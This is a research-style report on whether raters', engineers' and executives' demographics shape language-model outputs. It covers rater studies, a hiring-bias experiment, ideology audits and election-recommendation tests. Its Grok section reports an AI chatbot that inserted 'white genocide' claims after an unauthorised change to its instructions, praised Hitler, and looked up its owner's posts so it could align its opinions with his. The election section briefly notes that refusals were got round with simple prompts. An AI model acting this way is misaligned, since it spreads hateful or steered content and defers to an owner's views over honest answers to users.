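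Women are a minority in the AI field, but estimates of their share differ. In 2026, UN Women put it at 30 percent of the global AI workforce, a figure that its *Artificial Intelligence and gender equality* attributes to the 2023 Global Gender Gap Report. UNDP estimates that women make up 22 percent of AI professionals and a lower share at senior levels. Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UN Women Warns Gender Gap in AI is Hardwiring Bias into Tech* (2026) reports that women hold 16 percent of AI research positions.

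These numbers probably differ because they are based on different definitions of an AI job. None covers race or the particular teams that train the leading models. They also include little information about raters. Developers publish very little about raters, whom they often hire through contractors.

### How well demographics predict a rating

Raters are easier to study than engineers because researchers can show many people the same text and record their demographics. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness.

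The researchers tested gender, age, politics and ethnicity against each of the five qualities, and only 7 of the 20 combinations showed a significant difference. On average, men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic and 20.9 percent less stereotyped than women did. Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did, and people aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6 percent less helpful than the youngest group did.

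A difference between averages can be real and still say little about any one person. For two groups of equal size, the share of all the variation in ratings that group membership accounts for is

share = d² / (d² + 4)

where d is the gap between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation within a group.

| Gap between averages (d) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% |
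| 0.2 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 20.0% |

The percentages that Ali and colleagues report are probably differences in odds, which their kind of regression normally produces. If so, the 18 percent gap in toxicity corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 0.11, and gender accounts for roughly 0.3 percent of the variation. The largest gap, 40.6 percent in helpfulness, corresponds to about 2 percent of the variation at most. These are rough conversions, not the researchers' own figures, but nearly all the variation evidently lies between individuals or between answers.

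Agreement within groups was also low. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, and ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 in the other groups. A developer who replaced one woman with another could change the ratings considerably without changing the pool's demographics.

Even the direction of the gender gap varies across studies. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) cites an earlier study of Wikipedia comments in which women gave lower toxicity ratings than men, the opposite of what Ali and colleagues found.

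Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing people's demographic groups helps a model predict their ratings. They used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans of whether online comments were toxic, and trained a model to predict each person's judgements of comments it had not seen that person rate. One version learned only from the person's other ratings. A second added a component for the person's demographic group. A third had the same component, but the researchers shuffled people between groups at random so that the group labels were meaningless. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to toxic and harmless comments.

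| Raters | No group information | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |

Real group labels worked no better than meaningless ones, and the result was the same for age, education and sexual orientation. The paper's title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. The test is demanding, however, because the model already had many ratings from each person and may have learned from them whatever the group label would have added. Demographics could still be useful to someone who knew nothing else about a rater.

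Newer work suggests that raters' demographics affect their ratings of some texts but not others. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed several collections of ratings of harmful language, allowing for some individuals being harsher than others. In two of the collections, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself, and the words in the comment mattered far more. But in the offensiveness data, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. The statistical method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed gaps as slight as the one between men and women in the chatbot ratings.

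Maurer and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Sap and others in which more conservative raters judged anti-Black statements less toxic than other raters did, but judged posts in African American English more toxic. Averaging across all kinds of text would hide that pattern. A developer who balanced a rater pool only by race and gender might also leave it politically unbalanced.

Developers who use AI models as raters could in principle tell a model to judge as a member of a group missing from their raters, but the evidence that this works is weak. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested AI judges with 11 demographic profiles on rating politeness, and only 5 of the profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which that group actually differs from the average. The instruction mostly pushed all the ratings up or down together, regardless of the group.

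### Training models on one group's ratings

Differences between raters affect users only if they change the model's answers, which Ali and colleagues also tested. They used direct preference optimization to fine-tune seven small models on ratings from one group at a time: women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black raters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the fine-tuned models' answers.

On a scale from 0 to 1, answers from models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than answers from models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049, and training on white raters' instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046. All three differences were statistically significant. The effects were limited to the quality that people had rated, so training on women's toxicity ratings did not change emotional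 awareness.

Technical decisions mostly had larger effects on toxicity than the raters' gender did.

| Choice in training | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of yes or no | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's verdict | 0.084 |
| Every rating instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information. That may be right, but raters disagreed about 85 percent of the answers, so keeping only unanimous ratings also leaves much less data to learn from. The smaller amount of data probably explains part of the last gap.

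This is the most direct evidence that raters' demographics can affect a model's outputs, but it has two weaknesses. The effects were consistent across seven models, but all seven learned from the same samples of raters. With only about three raters per answer, the women and the men must also have rated partly different answers. A chance difference between the samples of women and men would appear in every model.

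The other weakness is that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may match some groups' standards better than others', even though it agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. If it matches white annotators better than Black ones, as most models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* did, it would give higher scores to models trained on white raters' idea of emotional awareness. The lower score for models trained on Black raters' ratings would then not mean that their answers were worse.

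The effect might also be larger in a commercial assistant, because the reward formula magnifies raters' slight preferences when its penalty is weak.

### Whether "delve" came from African raters

ChatGPT used "delve" so often that many readers took it as a sign of AI writing. The best-known claim about raters is that the model may have picked up the word from them. The journalist Alex Hern suggested this in the *Guardian*'s TechScape newsletter in 2024, reasoning that companies outsource rating work to African countries and that "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

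In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) investigated where the habit came from. They searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason. They then had GPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts and kept the words it used more often than human scientists did. This left 21 words, including "intricate", "underscores" and several forms of "delve". "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

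They then looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different national varieties, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any of them. This counts against the Nigerian explanation, though only weakly for "delve" itself. Most of the collections contain about a million words, and "delve" appeared about 0.6 times per million words in the 2020 abstracts. If it is that rare elsewhere, a collection of this size would contain it once or not at all, compared with about three times for a variety that used it five times as often, and that difference is too small to detect reliably.

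There is better evidence that post-training as a whole contributes. Juzek and Ward gave human-written and GPT-written abstracts to two versions of Llama 2 and measured how well each version predicted the text.

| Abstracts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The GPT-written abstracts were slightly less predictable than the human ones for the base model, but clearly more predictable for the post-trained model. Something in post-training therefore seems to move a model towards this style. The comparison cannot show whether the 21 words or some other feature of the text made the difference, or whether the example answers or the ratings used in post-training caused the shift.

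To test the role of ratings, the researchers asked 201 people in India to choose between paired abstracts, with several of the words in only one of each pair. They chose India because little is public about who rates answers for AI companies. The participants showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the other version about 58 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI. The abstracts were also flawed, since GPT-3.5 had to insert the words whether or not they suited the content.

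In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), human evaluators did favour the overused words. This makes ratings a more likely source of the overuse, but the researchers leave open whether the evaluators' demographics or the task itself explains the preference. A tired, badly paid rater may treat an elaborate word as a quick sign of quality, wherever that rater lives. Another possibility is that younger people like these words.

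The suggestion about African raters remains a guess, because nobody has compared the choices of Nigerian and other raters, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the relevant raters were Nigerian. It also fits poorly with other features of the models' English. ChatGPT's replies in the 2024 dialect study kept far more features of standard American English than of Nigerian English.

The claim can also do harm. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) criticises the debate for treating African English as legitimate only when it does not resemble machine output. A Nigerian who has always written "delve" may now appear to have used a chatbot.

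### The Columbia experiment on engineers

For engineers, the main evidence is a field experiment at Columbia University. In their registered plan, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), in *Biased Programmers?*, set out to measure how much of an algorithm's bias comes from "biased programmers" and how much from "biased training data". The results appeared in a four-page summary by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, with the subtitle *Or Biased Data?*

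About 400 engineers took part. Roughly four fifths were students at a machine learning bootcamp, who did the task as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from biographical details like those in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people whose scores the engineer had not seen. This produced 8.2 million predictions, which the researchers could compare with the real scores. They also had each program assess pairs of candidates who differed only in gender.

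The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

- training data from a skewed sample, selected in a way that was biased against women
- training data from a representative sample
- the skewed data, with a short reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the skewed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for a skewed sample

Within each condition, they also varied the rewards for accuracy.

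Bias came mostly from the data. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs, though a third of the improvement came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with better data worked longer and responded more to the rewards. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most did not understand it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

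The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on an Implicit Association Test about gender and careers wrote less biased programs than other engineers.

This finding is weaker than the one about data. The researchers could assign data at random but not gender or race, and women who choose a machine learning bootcamp may resemble the men there more than they resemble women in general. About 29 percent of the engineers were women, but only about 5 percent, or some 20 people, were Black or Latino. With so few Black and Latino engineers, the experiment could easily have missed a large difference. The summary also gives no margin of error for the comparison, so readers cannot tell how large a missed difference might be.

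### Shared errors and shared bias

The engineers' demographics did show in one respect. Two men's programs were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other than a man's and a woman's were, so averaging predictions across genders improved accuracy. The reason is a standard result in statistics. If two programs are equally accurate, the error of their average has the variance

variance of the average = variance of one program × (1 + r) / 2

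where r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that r is 0.6 for two men and 0.2 for a man and a woman. Averaging the two men's predictions reduces the variance by 20 percent, and averaging across genders reduces it by 40 percent.

Averaging helps only with errors that differ between the programs. If both programs underestimate women's scores by 5 points, so does their average. The mixed pairs' better predictions were therefore not necessarily fairer.

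VentureBeat first reported the experiment under a headline that called white men the worst at reducing AI bias. It then corrected the headline and the text, noting that it had misinterpreted the findings. The corrected article describes everyone as about equally biased, but still concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases". The experiment actually found that diverse teams reduce the chance of compounding errors.

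### From maths scores to language models

The Columbia task differs from building a chatbot in ways that could make engineers' demographics matter either more or less. Each engineer worked alone, and the researchers formed the "teams" afterwards by averaging predictions, so the experiment included no conversation between teammates. The argument for diverse teams is mostly about such conversation, as when someone asks why every doctor in the test stories is a man.

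The engineers also received ready-made data, while the developers of a language model choose the sources, filters and example answers. If a different team would have chosen differently, the resulting difference would count as an effect of data in an experiment like Columbia's, even though people caused it. A finding that bias comes mostly from the data therefore doesn't rule out responsibility on the part of the people who selected that data.

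A maths score also has a correct value, and rewards for accuracy push every engineer towards it. There is no correct value for the gender of an invented doctor or for how a chatbot should answer a question about immigration, so developers have to decide what they want, and their own views can influence the result more. But the largest decisions about an assistant involve many people, written policies and tests, which may reduce the influence of any one engineer's background.

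### Studies of team diversity in 2026

In two newer studies, people worked together. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026), 54 software students worked in random pairs on plans for an AI system to help a bank approve loans. Each pair gave each of 24 proposed features a priority from 1 to 4. Eight features promoted fairness, eight risked unfairness and eight were neutral. One of the risky features would have flagged applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

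The researchers compared the 13 pairs that included at least one LGBTQ student with the 14 that did not.

| Average per pair | With an LGBTQ member | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features given lowest priority (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Both combined (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Clear mistakes, such as top priority for a risky feature | 2.15 | 2.29 |

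The mixed pairs rejected about one more risky feature each, which fits the idea that they notice more problems. But they also gave top priority to fewer of the fair features, so their combined advantage was 0.42 decisions out of 16. The researchers considered 27 pairs too few for significance tests, so the word "promotes" in the title is too strong. They also collected several demographic traits after the task and chose sexual orientation because it divided the pairs most evenly, but other traits might have given a different answer. The students only ranked features on paper, so there were no system outputs to check.

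de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, an interview study that shares two researchers with the student experiment, covers professionals instead. They questioned 25 people on four AI projects at one software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal. The projects included a sign-language translator, a facial recognition system for a cosmetics firm and an educational use of language models. From the answers, the researchers derived six roles for team diversity, among them spotting bias, encouraging empathy and acting as a safeguard.

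Some answers describe specific events. One participant recalled that having a deaf colleague had led the team to rethink how users would interact with the product. Others said that mixed-gender teams had found places where the software's logic treated men's experience as the default. These accounts are useful evidence that people with different backgrounds sometimes notice different problems, and UNDP's version of the argument requires only that.

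The interviews are much weaker evidence that the resulting systems were less biased. They recorded what people believed about their own teams, and the researchers did not measure any system's outputs or compare these projects with similar ones by less diverse teams. People who value diversity may also remember the times it helped more readily than the times a diverse team missed something.

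## Whether company leaders' demographics show in the model

A chief executive can influence a model more than any single rater or engineer can. But as with development teams, a leader's gender or race can show in the model's answers only if leaders from different groups make different decisions and those decisions change the model.

### Two predictions and few cases to test them on

If leaders' demographics affect a model's answers, models from companies with demographically different leaders should differ in corresponding ways, and a company's model should answer differently after a leader from another demographic group takes over.

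There are hardly any cases for testing the first prediction. In late 2024, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were all men, as were those of the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Women held other senior posts. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, and Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024.

One exception among the chief executives would not have provided much evidence. Suppose a woman led one of five companies, and its model wrote about more female doctors than any of the other four. Even if leadership had no effect, that company would have a one in five chance of ranking first. With one woman among n leaders, the chance is 1/n, so it would take 20 companies to reduce it to the 5 percent that researchers usually require.

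A change of leader is a better test in principle, because much else about the company stays the same. But models change quickly under any leader, so the comparison has to subtract the change at other companies:

effect = (after − before at the company with a new leader) − (after − before at the others)

If women's share of fictional doctors rose from 60 to 72 percent at the first company and from 60 to 70 percent at its rivals, the estimated effect would be 2 points. Even those 2 points might come from a new strategy rather than the new leader's demographics, since boards often replace a leader to change strategy. The closest case was at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. She held the post for about three days, far too short a time to affect a model.

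Conversely, a model's answers often change while the company's leader stays the same. Altman led OpenAI when it released GPT-3.5, which favoured white and male applicants in a hiring audit, and GPT-4o-mini, which favoured Black and female ones. He also led it when it released GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which differed widely in how often they made animals masculine. His demographics were the same each time, so they cannot explain these differences.

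### Political figures described by 19 models

For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people. The models came from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East, and the researchers queried them in November and December 2024.

The people came from a database built on Wikipedia. All were born after 1850, were alive in 1920 or later, and had a Wikipedia summary in each of the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). All activists, diplomats and political scientists who met these conditions were included, while people in less political jobs also had to be more famous. The researchers queried each model only in the languages it officially supports, which gave 68 combinations of model and language.

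Each test had two stages. In the example from Buyl and colleagues' (2024) preprint of the study, the researchers first prompted the model with "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then gave the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thinks of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five answers from "very negative" to "very positive", scored as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Claude classified its own description of Snowden as neutral.

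This design is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire is, because the first prompt is a request for information rather than for an opinion. But each model rates its own text, so two models' scores can differ because of how they write or how they rate text.

To compare ideologies, the researchers had a language model label each person with tags such as support for civil liberties or opposition to the European Union. The average scores for the 61 tags formed a profile for each combination of model and language. The researchers then used a statistical method to find the directions in which the profiles differed most. The main direction ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation. The next accounted for 11.3 percent and had a position critical of China at one end.

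The prompt's language clearly affected the answers. Prompts in English, French and Spanish produced similar profiles, with higher scores for people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Answers in Chinese were more favourable to supporters of the Chinese state, and answers in Russian were more critical of the West.

Models from different regions differed in similar ways. Western models favoured people associated with equality and human rights, while models from Arab countries rated those people lower and differed most from the other models. The researchers also compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models favoured were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and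 Chinese leaders.

Region and language are hard to separate in these results. The two models from Arab countries answered only in Arabic and English, while five of the Western models answered in all six languages, so language may account for part of any regional gap. The comparison between American companies avoids this problem because it uses only English.

| Company | Chief executive in late 2024 | Born in | Ideology of its models in English |
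|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Sundar Pichai | India | Most favourable to progressive figures |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | United States | Closer to Google's |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | United States | Closer to xAI's |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | United States | Closer to xAI's |
| xAI | Elon Musk | South Africa | Most favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty |

Leaders' gender cannot explain these differences, since all five are men. Their countries of birth do not explain them either, because the models from the three US-born leaders' companies are split between the two ends. Their politics is also a poor fit. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), Musk has given Republicans more than $445 million and Altman donated to Democrats for many years, but their companies' models had similar profiles in 2024.

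The "creators" in the study's title are companies and countries. Buyl and colleagues did not analyse the race or gender of company leaders. They suggest that a model's region affects its answers through the choice of training data, the languages it must support and moderation policies that follow local norms or laws. They did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

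Waight and colleagues found news scripted by China's government in training text. Such news can make a model more favourable to that government even if no executive at the company developing the model shares the government's views.

Models from the same country can also differ because their developers have different customers. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than other Chinese models were, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues think Alibaba is aiming at an international market and Baidu at a domestic one. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter given how many people will use the models.

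### How similar rival companies' models are

On other requests, models from rival companies give very similar answers. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models from various developers, and most of the models scored left of centre on most of the tests. These models are now old, but newer ones still share a lean on American polls.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same kind of convergence in creative and everyday requests. They tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists a and b was

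similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. China's DeepSeek-V3 was almost as similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to a Chinese rival, Alibaba's Qwen-Max (0.82). When asked to advertise a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

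These scores suggest much more convergence than there is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence.

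Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They didn't ask people for the same metaphor, and people might often choose rivers too, because the comparison is an old cliché.

Jiang and colleagues do not know why rival models converge, but they mention shared data sources and training on text written by other models as possible causes. Similar leaders might also contribute, but a shared river metaphor is not evidence of this, and DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models wrote similar advertising copy even though the companies' leaders have different nationalities. These studies did not measure how the models represent demographic groups, so rival models could use similar metaphors and still describe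 women differently.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

A leader can quickly and visibly affect a model's answers, as happened with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Grok also replies to posts on X, Musk's social network.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One was a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's hidden instructions had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI promised further checks. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident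 that February, and that it published the instructions after the May incident.

Musk was born and raised in South Africa, so of all the Grok episodes, this one comes closest to a leader's background appearing in the answers. But his birthplace is not evidence that he ordered the change, and xAI says someone broke its rules. An instruction put the topic into the replies, and it would have had the same effect whoever wrote it.

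xAI authorized that summer's changes to Grok. In June, a user received an answer from Grok that violence by right-wing Americans tended to be more deadly. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI had instructed it to give "politically incorrect" answers and, Fortune (2025) reported, to assume that some media information was biased. Within days, Grok was generating praise of Hitler and referring to itself as "MechaHitler". xAI then removed the directive, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A week later, the company restored a similar one.

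The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper tested the effect of xAI's instructions. Reporters gave Grok 41 questions from a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, each time with the instructions xAI had used on a different date. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData (2025) quotes the *Times* as reporting that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, so Musk had some control over the answers, but not precise control.

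Some of the changes concerned gender. Grok gave the number of genders as "potentially infinite" on 8 July and as only two on 11 July. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts another case, in which a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation and Grok's answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

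The *Times* also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Both versions have the same owner, so the difference must come from the company's instructions rather than the owner's gender, race or birthplace.

Musk's opinions also reached Grok without an instruction to follow them. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reports that this behaviour surprised some experts. The Decoder (2025) found no official instruction behind it.

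xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had made it, Grok then looked up what the company or Musk had said, so that it could align itself with them. xAI changed the instructions to stop this. The behaviour depended on Musk being the owner and having posted his views. An owner of another race or gender who had posted the same views would presumably have had the same effect, while a white South African man who kept his views private would have given Grok nothing to find.

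### Election recommendations in October 2026

A striking recent contrast between two companies' models comes from the 2026 American midterm elections. On 21 October, a research group called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races, three times per race. It used the companies' APIs, let the models search the web and told them to name one candidate without hedging. A Taiwanese news report, *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), gives the counts.

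| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Anything else | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The widely reported figures of 97 percent Democratic for GPT and 92 percent Republican for Grok exclude refusals. With refusals included, GPT's share falls to 75 percent and Grok's to 66 percent. Requiring the models to give a single name also exaggerates any preference, as forced choices do in hiring audits.

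The answers seem to match the owners' politics if Altman's older donations count for more than his recent ones, which have gone increasingly to Republicans, but a second test makes that reading doubtful. When the researchers turned off web search for 30 of the races, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, but Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three. Tapan Parikh, a Cornell professor who worked on the study, concluded that GPT's choice comes mostly from the model itself, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds.

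Grok's answers cited X 41 percent of the time, a conservative Christian voter guide 39 percent of the time and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, 23 percent of the time. GPT relied mainly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. The requests to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers could not see or remove. That text may be instructions, so the study cannot show whether xAI steered the searches on purpose.

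Ordinary users might not get these answers. Both companies' chat apps refused the same question, and OpenAI told reporters the test does not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT. Parikh said simple prompts got around the refusals and produced similar recommendations.

Musk and Altman are both white men, so their race and gender don't explain the differences between the two models here. Comparing companies is also becoming harder. In October 2026, Musk said that a product called Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). A test of that product could measure the decisions of two companies with different leaders.

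### An influence that all leaders share

Comparing companies has a deeper limitation, which is that it cannot detect an influence that all their leaders have in common. Suppose that a model's score on some test of bias is

score = a + b × m + c

where a is what all models share, such as similar training text, b is the effect of having a man in charge, m is 1 if a man leads the company and 0 if a woman does, and c is everything particular to the company. For two companies led by men, the difference in scores is

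(a + b + c₁) − (a + b + c₂) = c₁ − c₂

The effect b raises or lowers every company's score by the same amount, so it cancels out whatever its size. It also can't be distinguished from an effect of the shared training text. The same applies to any other trait that the leaders share, such as wealth or a technical career.

Such an effect would most likely appear in companies' priorities. For example, the ratings in *StereoTales* suggest that companies have put more work into gender than into age, religion and income. One possible reason is that their leaders overlook the other traits. Another is that journalists and researchers have criticised gender bias for longer and built more tests for it. Either way, all the models would be weak in the same places, so more comparisons between the same companies would not show which explanation is right.

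The lack of a visible link between leaders' demographics and models' answers is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect. The Grok episodes show that a leader's decisions can matter, but not that a leader from a different demographic group would have decided otherwise. The Columbia experiment could compare programs that women and men wrote for the same task, but researchers cannot give several chief executives the same model and see what each does with it. Companies' internal records would be more informative than another test of finished models if they showed who proposed, funded and rejected corrections for particular groups.
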